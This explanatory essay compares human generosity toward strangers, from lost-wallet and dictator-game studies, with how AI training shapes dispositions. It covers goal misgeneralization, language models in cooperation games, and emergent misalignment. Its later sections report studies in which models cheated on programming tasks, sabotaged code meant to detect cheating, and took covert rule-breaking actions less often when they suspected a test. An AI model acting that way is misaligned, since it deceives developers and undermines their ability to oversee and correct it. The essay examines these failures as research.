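Jan Stoop (2014), in *From the lab to the field*, found that people were about equally generous whether or not they were students, sat in a laboratory, or knew about the experiment. He first arranged for households in the Netherlands to receive a transparent envelope of cash addressed to someone else. They could keep the money or send it on, and did not know that anyone was studying their choice. He then changed the setting step by step until he reached an ordinary laboratory experiment with students.

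*Civic honesty around the globe* (Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest test of this kind, which involved more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices and other public places, handed an employee at the counter a wallet they said they had found in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a clear case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held money, worth about 13 dollars in the United States and adjusted elsewhere to local prices. The researchers recorded whether the employee wrote to the owner.

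On average, employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. The difference went in the same direction in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum:

| Money in the wallet | Share reported |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About 13 dollars | 61% |
| About 94 dollars | 72% |

In the same three countries, employees were about nine percentage points less likely to report a wallet with money if it contained no key. A key is worthless to the finder but valuable to the owner, so part of the motive seems to be concern for the owner. This concern cannot explain the whole effect of money. People surveyed by Cohn and colleagues said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

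People in all of these situations may be applying the same rules about property, with results that differ depending on who had a claim to the money. The chips at the bus stop belonged to the person who received them, and a stranger waiting for a bus had no claim to a share. The envelope and the wallet belonged to somebody with a name and an address, and most people have learned that keeping such things is wrong. The laboratory dictator game falls between these cases. The money had just come from the experimenter, both players had turned up for the same session, and the request to divide the money suggests that the other player has some claim to it.

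This fits norm psychology better than any theory in which a stranger's face or presence triggers generosity. The potential recipient at the bus stop got nothing, even though he was standing nearby in plain view, which is closer to an ancestral encounter than having an unseen partner. The wallet results are also a problem for a simple cost calculation, because keeping 94 dollars is more tempting than keeping 13, and the break-even probability rises with the size of the favour.

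An error-management theorist could reply that Las Vegas is full of people who are leaving, so a low estimate of meeting again was probably correct. The theorist could add that the employees were not anonymous, since the person who handed in the wallet had seen them and could come back, and that keeping $94 might get them into more trouble than keeping $13. Cohn and colleagues checked whether cameras or other people nearby explained their results, and found little evidence that they did. But neither they nor Winking and Mizer varied the chance of meeting again, so their studies show how much the meaning of a situation matters but do not directly test the effect of repetition.

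### Benefits of helping outside the laboratory

Raihani and Bshary draw a different lesson from the gap between games and everyday life. They think researchers have mistaken an unusual case for the standard one. Giving up a seat or carrying a stranger's pram downstairs resembles the dictator game, in that one stranger helps another and leaves. But the game removes nearly every way the helper might benefit, whereas ordinary encounters usually leave several.

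Some of these routes depend on the recipient, who may return or become a lasting partner, and others depend on bystanders. If bystanders prefer helpful people as partners, a helper can gain even if nobody repays her, because someone may choose her as a friend, housemate or spouse for their own benefit. People then have reason to compete to be helpful, and gossip spreads word of their help to those who were not there. Delton and colleagues left third parties out of their simulations, but they expect that damage to reputation would have selected even more strongly against defecting on strangers.

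A helper may also gain from the result itself, like the driver who clears a snowdrift. Raihani and Bshary suspect that many of the group efforts usually explained by competition between groups have this form. An extra defender of a village, for example, can matter greatly when there are just too few defenders and hardly at all when there are plenty. They suggest that public goods games in which every contribution adds the same amount may exist mainly in laboratories.

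They argue that a kindness to a stranger could be rewarded by any of these routes, but they don't estimate how often this happens. The rate must be close to zero for a traveller who tips a waiter abroad, and it is probably not much higher for someone who gives up a seat on a city bus. The argument is plausible for such cases mainly because the favours are small. It also explains too little about the wallets, which people returned more often when they held more money, even though the favour was then larger.

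Raihani and Bshary say experiments could fill a gap in the evidence on whether people readily forgive someone who starts badly and then improves, as critics of error management assume. They also want games that copy the conditions of real encounters more closely, for instance by letting players leave a partner or contribute a little at a time. If generosity to strangers changed sharply when one of these options became available, that would be better evidence about what the disposition is for than another anonymous game that offers none of them.

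## Comparing natural selection with the training of AI systems

Several writers on AI safety think that training resembles natural selection in that both reward behaviour in one range of situations and leave behind dispositions that then operate in others. If they are right, researchers could use trained systems to study misfires whose history is known. Nobody knows how many strangers ancestral people met only once, but the developers of an AI system know far more about its past because they chose its training tasks and recorded its scores.

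### Dispositions and the processes behind them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described the biological side of this comparison in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. He took the phrase from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who later co-wrote the 2011 simulations of one-shot cooperation. Someone who eats chocolate is satisfying an inherited taste for sugar, not trying to pass on her genes. Yudkowsky compares her to a toaster, which will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf because it contains only the mechanism its designer made, not the designer's purpose.

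In a longer passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, Tooby and Cosmides add that selection cannot adjust an organism's behaviour to its particular situation and can only favour rules that worked well over many situations. But those rules need not be crude. The simulated agents of Delton and colleagues also executed an inherited rule, which took account of evidence that a partner would return.

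Training an AI system usually means adjusting the numbers inside a neural network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what this process optimises a system for and what the system itself pursues, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap has no goal. People do have goals, and these differ from what natural selection favoured, as when people decide not to have children.

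Hubinger and colleagues give an example from AI of an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. The two behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent's goal pseudo-aligned, because it matches the intended goal only under training conditions. They use evolution to explain the idea, but their argument doesn't depend on it. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

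Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents trained by reward will not generally come to want reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as spotting rubbish and picking it up, but strengthens thoughts about the button only if the robot was already having them. Turner rejects the inference that training must produce agents that seek high reward because it selects for high reward. He considers it invalid as it stands, since evolution selected for genetic success without producing organisms that seek it.

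On this account, the robot should keep binning rubbish after someone disconnects the button, at least until further training changes its behaviour. The argument is less secure for language models. They are trained on text about rewards and training before anyone rewards them, so they may already have thoughts about reward that later rewards could strengthen.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one training was meant to instil. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was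 always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, agents still navigated the level skilfully, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end. The more often the coin's position had varied in training, the less often this happened. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. They also found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

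That finding bears on the dispute over ancestral strangers. If a few exceptions in training can teach an agent to separate two things that usually go together, then the real strangers whom Fehr and Henrich found in forager life might have taught people to separate one-shot encounters from repeated ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because CoinRun levels with a displaced coin still gave the full reward for finding it, and a video-game agent learns very differently from a species.

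A misfire also differs slightly from goal misgeneralization. If an assistant stays honest when nobody will grade its answer, its honesty is a misfire because the disposition brings no reward there. But its developers wanted an honest assistant, so its goal has generalized as they hoped. An agent that runs past the coin shows both, since it earns nothing and fails to do what its trainers intended.

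### Repeated encounters and graded episodes

An episode is one attempt at a task, such as a level of a game or a conversation with a user. The proposed likeness pairs the parts as follows:

| Cooperation between people | Training an AI system |
|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | An episode whose grade changes the system |
| One-shot interaction | An episode that no grade follows |
| Noisy cue, such as an accent or the distance from home | Anything in the input that helps to tell the two apart, such as wording typical of a test |
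| Benefits from the partner in later rounds | Reward |
| Disposition to cooperate with strangers | Behaviour that reward has strengthened, running whether or not a grade follows |

Natural selection and training differ in how much a wasted favour matters. In the simulations, one left an agent with fewer offspring. An ungraded training episode doesn't change the network, so training doesn't penalise kindness there. The behaviour that earns good grades is therefore the better policy if the input leaves any chance of a grade, which makes the break-even probability effectively zero.

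Training of this kind therefore gives a system no reason to learn to withhold good behaviour when a grade is unlikely. A system might still do so because it has acquired another aim, such as saving effort, that conflicts with good behaviour. Researchers who train agents on the games themselves can also score one-shot rounds, so that cooperating in them lowers an agent's score.

Two predictions follow from the table. They are inferences from the comparison, not published results.

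- A disposition that ignores the cue should persist even when the system is certain that no reward will follow.
- A policy that weighs the chance of reward should weaken as the system becomes more certain that there will be none.

An experimenter could test whether a system works carefully out of habit or calculation by telling it how likely its answer is to be graded and gradually lowering that probability. The result depends on the range tested. Suppose a system weighs the effort of careful work at 1 and a good grade at 20. It should work carefully whenever the chance of a grade is above 5 percent, so an experimenter who compared only 50 percent with 10 percent would see no change and could mistake calculation for habit.

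Behaviour during training is no substitute for such a test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, observes that rival forecasts share one justification, which is that the predicted system could behave well enough for training to favour it. This applies to systems that want reward, systems with a collection of context-dependent habits, and systems with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up from 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that systems with different motives can behave almost identically in training but lead to radically different results once people use them.

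Trained behaviour that persists in use is also hard to interpret. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant expects that a system seeking whatever training favours would probably behave much the same in use as in training. One possible reason is that the system can never be sure that no grade will follow, since developers can store a conversation and score it months later. Delton and colleagues similarly argued that an encounter becomes one-shot only in retrospect. A system that simply cares about the people it helps would also keep helping, even with no chance of reward, just as a strong reciprocator would keep cooperating in an anonymous game.

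So weakening is the more informative outcome, because it would show that the system's behaviour depends on the prospect of a grade. Persistence could come from a habit, doubt about the announcement or a goal unrelated to grades.

### Direct updates, chosen episodes and imitation

Natural selection changes behaviour indirectly. It alters the proportions of genes, the genes help to build brains, and the brains then learn for a lifetime. Training repeatedly adjusts the same network that produced the behaviour, after episodes of that behaviour. In this respect, training is more like a person picking up habits than a species evolving. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people are born with very few specific goals, such as suckling, and acquire the rest from feedback.

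The essay also notes that people go on learning while they act, whereas the networks of many AI systems stop changing after a training cut-off. In the experiments by Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, players who moved from long games to short ones soon lost the habit of cooperating. An AI system whose network no longer changes could keep an unrewarded habit indefinitely, although it may still adapt within a single conversation. Misfires might therefore last longer in AI systems than in people.

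Developers also choose the episodes and decide what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task resembles breeding animals more than it resembles natural selection. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers. The comparison seems right, since a breeder, unlike nature, has a result in mind and can discard animals that don't show it. Breeding can still produce dispositions that misfire, as when a sheepdog tries to herd children.

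Developers choose the training episodes, so they can control the cue in a way that was not possible in ancestral environments. They cannot grade ungraded episodes, but they can grade episodes that look ungraded. If they do this often enough, looking private is no longer good evidence that an episode is private, and a system that relied on it would receive bad grades. Results from CoinRun give some reason to think that such variety in training helps, though a system might also learn to look for subtler signs of privacy.

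Training differs most from natural selection in that a language model learns to imitate people before anyone rewards its behaviour. It starts by predicting a vast amount of human writing, including thank-you letters, advice on tipping and research papers about the dictator game. A model that shares money with a stranger may be repeating what people say and do in such situations. That is closer to the norm learning that Zefferman and Henrich describe in humans than to cooperation shaped by a history of favours that benefited the giver.

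Imitation complicates both predictions. If a model learned kindness from human writing, grades never had to reinforce it, and it may persist when the model is told that it won't be graded. But people often give less when nobody can see them, as most of the dictators in Hoffman's envelope experiment did. A model that imitates people accurately might therefore also give less when it is anonymous, without considering whether it could be rewarded. Comparing the same model before and after reward training would help separate the effects of imitation from those of reward.

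### Arguing from evolution

The comparison became controversial because some writers use it to predict disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that evolution shaped humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception, so developers should not expect to get what they train for either. A related forecast, the "sharp left turn", is that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead, much as human abilities leapt ahead of biological evolution, while the methods that kept the systems' behaviour in check stop working.

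Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap in capabilities to the gap between how fast brains learn and how slowly evolution works. A brain that makes just two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. In most animals, nearly everything the brain has learned is lost at death. Pope estimates that once human culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of this learning, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than it had through evolution. He doesn't expect a similar leap in AI, because developers don't put billions of times more effort into training learners they then delete than into the process that designs them.

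Pope's other objection, which bears directly on misfires, is to the common description of humans as trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. He points out that a modern human learns afresh from birth, so ancestral and modern people are two separate training runs. A difference between them therefore does not show how a trained system behaves in a new situation. He thinks learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to AI than evolution is.

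How far this applies to kindness depends on how much of it people learn. If generosity to strangers comes mainly from habits formed in childhood and at work, as the social heuristics hypothesis holds, Pope is right that city dwellers and foragers had different training. If it comes from an innate expectation of meeting again, people in both environments inherit the same rule and the usual comparison still holds. The experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand avoids the problem because the same people went through the training and then faced the new situation in a single session.

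Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one episode of human history does not make evolution irrelevant to everything else. By that standard, he wrote, we would have to reject most arguments from comparable cases. Pope replied in the comments that he had rejected two specific moves: using the human leap as evidence for an AI leap, and trying to rescue evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development.

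Pope has the better case against using evolution to estimate how likely or how severe AI failures will be, because such estimates depend on natural selection and AI training working in similar ways. But Turner's argument doesn't need them to be similar. He uses evolution as a counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something always produces agents that want it, and one counterexample is enough to refute the rule.

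Other critics accept the analogy but dispute what it implies. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure, since it multiplied human genes. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* holds that, if the analogy works, AI systems should be much more likely to do the things they were selected for. For cooperation with strangers, this would mean that selection favoured helping the people one meets, which a traveller who tips a waiter abroad still does. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker objects that developers routinely train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for.

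CoinRun agents fit both the warning and that last objection to it. They learned to reach the coin in the situations where training had rewarded it, and went wrong only when the coin was no longer at the wall.

### Kindness and exploitation both carry over

This mechanism can carry over both good and bad dispositions. If graders reward honest help, a system may go on giving it when no grade follows. If they mistakenly reward flattery, or code that passes a test without solving the problem, those habits can carry over too. Similarly, human raiders who profited from attacking strangers could acquire a lasting readiness to attack harmless ones.

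Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) uses hunger to make a similar point. Ancestral scarcity left people with a strong drive to eat. This drive is not an aligned motive, but it does little damage where food is cheap. The essay argues that unintended preferences in AI systems become dangerous when the best way to satisfy them is to get around the developers' control, and it proposes that developers meet those that are easy to meet.

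In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that people who treat strange behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour in new situations as a sign that it is easier. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI developer Anthropic when he wrote this, thinks present systems behave fairly well in new situations, though not perfectly. He attributes some of this to their early exposure to human writing, which gives them concepts such as honesty before developers try to instil the matching motives. Natural selection could not build on a concept of genetic fitness in this way, because early humans had none.

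He also argues that safety will depend heavily on motives attached to actions themselves, such as a refusal to lie whatever the consequences. Such a refusal should hold whether or not anybody is going to check. Economists who study one-shot games treat this indifference to reward as a puzzle or even a mistake, but it makes honesty reliable once a developer has managed to instil it. A developer who has accidentally rewarded cheating, however, should hope that the system cheats only where it expects cheating to be rewarded.

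## Experiments on cooperation in trained agents and language models

Language models can play the same games as people. An experimenter describes the payoffs and any earlier rounds in words, and the model replies with a choice.

The points in these games do not change the model's network as reward in training does. A model that gives its points away therefore loses nothing, and one that keeps them may only be following an instruction to score highly. The games can show whether a model takes account of future rounds, but they provide only indirect evidence about the two predictions for training, that when no grade can follow, a habit will persist and a policy based on the chance of a grade will weaken.

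### Short and long games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal article 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 behaved much like GRIM, the unforgiving strategy from the simulations. If its partner defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It forgave such a partner only after the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Because all the games were the same length, they do not show whether the models would have behaved differently in longer ones. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 did not respond to the continuation probability.

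Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Their tournaments included language models and ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat. The prompt stated the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance of its ending, and asked the model to maximise its total score. The last two columns give the share of moves in which each model cooperated:

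| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 4 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner only if the chance of another round is above two thirds. That chance is 90 percent in the first row, 75 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. A player who worked this out would cooperate about as much in the second row as in the first and stop in the third, which is roughly what Gemini did.

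GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose to 95.7 percent when matches averaged only 1.3 rounds, but this need not mean that it became more inclined to cooperate. In matches that short, three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before any partner has provoked retaliation. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and they let agents reproduce according to their scores. In the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini died out after two of the five phases. The final population consisted of 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat, the strategy that opens by defecting.

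Newer models distinguish one-shot from repeated games more sharply. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and instructed each to maximise its own points. In four one-shot dilemmas, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Average payoffs were 7 on a scale where 0 means universal defection and 100 means full cooperation. They rose to 59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever model earns most, payoffs rose to 99 in repeated games and fell to 2 in one-shot games.

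Changing the continuation probability (w) from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 made no difference to the models' behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This does not show that they ignore the future once they see the word "repeated". Cooperating in this game lowers a player's own payoff by 1 (c) and raises the partner's by 2 (b), so by the condition w × b > c, reciprocity can be worthwhile whenever w is above one half. All three values are above one half, so a player who calculated perfectly would not have changed its behaviour either. A value below one half, such as 0.4, would have been more informative.

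They also found that players who changed partners every round but could see each partner's record cooperated more when further play was less likely. This result fits neither habit nor calculation.

The last round of a game with an announced length offers another test, because no player can respond to a choice made in it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) reports that people still cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of such rounds. He had 25 models play 38 kinds of game. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 began at nearly 100 percent and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten.

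Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake. A simpler description is that Opus 4.6 treated the last round like any other. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent had defected. Its opponents were fixed strategies, including one that always defects. If about 60 percent of them cooperated in round nine, these response rates alone would produce the 57 percent cooperation seen in the last round. Opus 4.6 would then have been reciprocating out of habit, even though doing so could no longer influence its opponent. However, Affonso ran only one trial for each pairing of a leading model with an opponent.

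Earlier rounds of a game can affect cooperation more than the number of rounds left. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents that included at least one with a selfish personality generally cooperated less in the last round of a repeated game than in a one-shot game, because they had already seen each other defect.

Researchers also have to describe correctly how the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which treated sustained cooperation as a departure from rational play in a game with a known maximum number of rounds. The models were never told the maximum, so cooperating with a partner who reciprocates could be rational.

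Gemini's behaviour resembles a policy of cooperating less when fewer future rounds are expected, while the behaviour of GPT-4o mini and Claude Opus resembles a persistent habit of cooperating. But the internet contains both advice to defect in one-shot games and praise for people who keep cooperating, so imitating online text could produce either pattern.

### Games that models have read about

Textbooks commonly use the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and teach that players should defect in a single game and reciprocate in a long one. A model that has learned this lesson can repeat it without weighing its options. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall is much less useful when endings are uncertain and opponents are unfamiliar, including other language models. They also found that the models' written explanations often discuss how long the match will last. This shows that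 the models took account of the stated probability of the match ending, but the textbook lesson also covers uncertain endings, so a model that imitated it well would write the same kind of explanation.

Many researchers therefore disguise the game. Akata and colleagues called the two actions F and J, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called them blue and yellow. Such labels remove the moral overtones of "cooperate" and "defect" but leave the payoffs recognisable. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often identified tic-tac-toe even when the rules omitted its name and replaced X and O with other letters. They recognised it much less often under heavier disguises, including a version told as a story. The models played about equally well either way, so recognising a game does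 not always mean relying on a memorised solution.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because it can make the familiar answer wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In one version of a ten-round dilemma, cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of last rounds. Defecting at the end is familiar in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, but here it lost points. Three of the ten models he could assess showed this pattern.

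He also changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, which made offers below 40 worth rejecting. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the usual human one in the ordinary game. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek's R1 set its threshold correctly. It was also the only one trained in reasoning.

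These errors are good evidence of imitation, since a policy based on the payoffs would not produce them. They are also unusual misfires, because the model applies a rule that worked for other players in another game. But Bin Tareaf's small models may not represent the leading ones, and their behaviour was unstable. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, so a modest difference between one-shot and repeated games is weak evidence if researchers tried only one wording.

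### Thinking before answering

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people are inclined to cooperate in a one-shot game until they think it through. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) adapted the best-known human test of this idea, a time-pressure experiment. When GPT-4o answered a one-shot public goods game directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it first worked through 15 reasoning steps, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

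They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary model's result to the reasoning model's. The first two columns give the percentage of trials in which the model cooperated, and the third gives the average share of the money it passed on.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
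| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but reasoning may not have been the cause. The o1 model differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as in how long it reasons. When the researchers switched on a thinking feature in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left the model otherwise identical, cooperation in the first two games barely fell. In the 15-step experiment, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and one list ended with an instruction to ensure its self-interest. If the model adopted that aim, a better understanding of the problem would not fully explain why it cooperated less.

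The dictator game results also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning exposes the selfish answer. DeepSeek R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave away 28 percent as dictator, which is the average for human dictators in the meta-analysis that Bin Tareaf uses as his benchmark. The match may be a coincidence, but a model that had memorized what economists recommend in the prisoner's dilemma and what people do in the dictator game would produce the same results.

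Attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games whether or not it reasoned, so reasoning could not lower its cooperation further. They speculate that this is because developers now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. The instruction to maximise points could also explain the defection. When they asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, it contributed to the public good about 20 percent of the time, much closer to Li and Shirado's figure with reasoning than without it.

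The evidence also conflicts on whether deliberation leaves cooperation unchanged in repeated games, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Li and Shirado had four copies of o1 play a ten-round public goods game and told them only that future interactions were uncertain. The copies contributed about 20 percent of the time throughout and earned an average of 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932. Bin Tareaf found that telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step removed almost all of its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in the repeated games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash earned about as much with reasoning as without it.

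The studies therefore offer some support for the prediction that cooperation weakens when a player notices that the other player cannot reward or punish its choice later. Imitation of human writing explains the results about as well. Quick answers in human writing often reflect etiquette, which favors sharing, while long analyses of the prisoner's dilemma mostly come from economics, where the conclusion is to defect. A model that writes out an analysis may therefore defect because it is imitating economics texts.

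### The same models at three stages of training

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared seven families of small models at three stages of training, which helps to separate the effects of imitation from those of reward. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which is still a form of imitation, and finally train it on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games against each other for 200 rounds, with a stated 99 percent chance that another round would follow.

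In one game, each of three players could pay to benefit the other two. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, base models paid about 54 percent of the time, models fine-tuned on examples paid between 13 and 16 percent, and models that had completed the final stage of training paid between 9 and 12 percent. Most of the drop therefore came before any training with rewards.

The base models' 54 percent result is not enough to conclude that they are kind and that training spoils them. It stayed the same when the total benefit to the others fell from 2.4 times the cost to 1.1 times, and tossing a coin would have produced nearly the same result. In other games the base models were well above 50 percent, so they were not always choosing at random, but they generally responded less to costs and benefits than the later versions did. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to treat the description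 as a problem with a solution.

Increasing the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 also affected the later versions more. Cooperation fell by an average of 8 percentage points in models fine-tuned on examples and 11 in those with the final training stage, but only 1 in base models. A longer history contains more evidence about the partner but also more old defections to retaliate against.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues kept the record of past play identical across versions and changed only the instructions about the future. The models' choices depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible further play. This is a cleaner comparison than one between one-shot and repeated games, because the models' experience is the same in both conditions. But nobody had rewarded these models for cooperating in repeated games, so the experiment cannot show whether a habit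 learned that way would persist once a last round was announced.

### Dispositions that spread beyond their training

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained Gemma 2, a small model from Google, directly on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that learn from their own scores in one-shot dilemmas tend to end up defecting, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, so Tennant's team used rewards that expressed a moral principle. Some versions lost points for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, while others earned the combined payoff of both players. Some of the resulting strategies carried over to several other two-player games. Moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy that the team had trained first.

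This is evidence that a disposition learned through reward can carry over to games where it was not rewarded. Imitation is a weaker explanation here because different rewards produced different behaviour in the same starting model. But the new games were also repeated, and in one of them, the stag hunt, both players do best when both cooperate, so cooperation there is not a misfire. A closer counterpart to Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue* would be to train one copy of a model on long games and another on short ones, then have both play anonymous one-shot games.

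*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also uses a single game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other. It fine-tunes GPT-4o to reproduce the choices that either a purely selfish player or a morally motivated one would make. The model learns from worked examples instead of reward, so any change in its behaviour outside the game would show how far the effects of imitation extend.

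Training a model to imitate bad behavior in one task can be enough to give it a bad disposition in unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for the idea of AI ruling over humans. It did this in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

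The researchers then changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the hostile answers disappeared, so training on bad code was not enough to cause them. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would deceive its users, a kind of character common in human writing, and to have behaved like that assistant in other conversations.

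Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar with reward, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. In about 12 percent of attempts at one test, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training in conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it used tools.

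A policy that pursued only good grades would cheat where cheating improved them and would gain nothing by sabotaging anything else. The spread from cheating to sabotage therefore fits the prediction that dispositions persist where nothing rewards them. But reward alone did not determine what spread. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away.

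The same act, with the same reward, thus led to different dispositions depending on what the act meant in context. This resembles norm psychology more than a transfer of habits. A player who bluffs in poker does not become a liar at home, because bluffing is within the rules. The results also suggest that imitation and reward can work together, with reward strengthening an act and the model learning from human writing what kind of character would act that way.

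### Behaviour in suspected tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the study that comes closest to testing whether good behaviour depends on being observed. It placed OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in situations where they could secretly break a rule or withhold information from users. Anti-scheming training made such covert actions much rarer but did not eliminate them. The models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation looked like a test.

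To find out whether suspicion of a test affected behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning showed more awareness of a test and more common when it showed less. This supports the prediction that good behaviour will weaken as the chance of being graded falls. It is more direct evidence than the games provide, because a test of an AI system may well affect its training.

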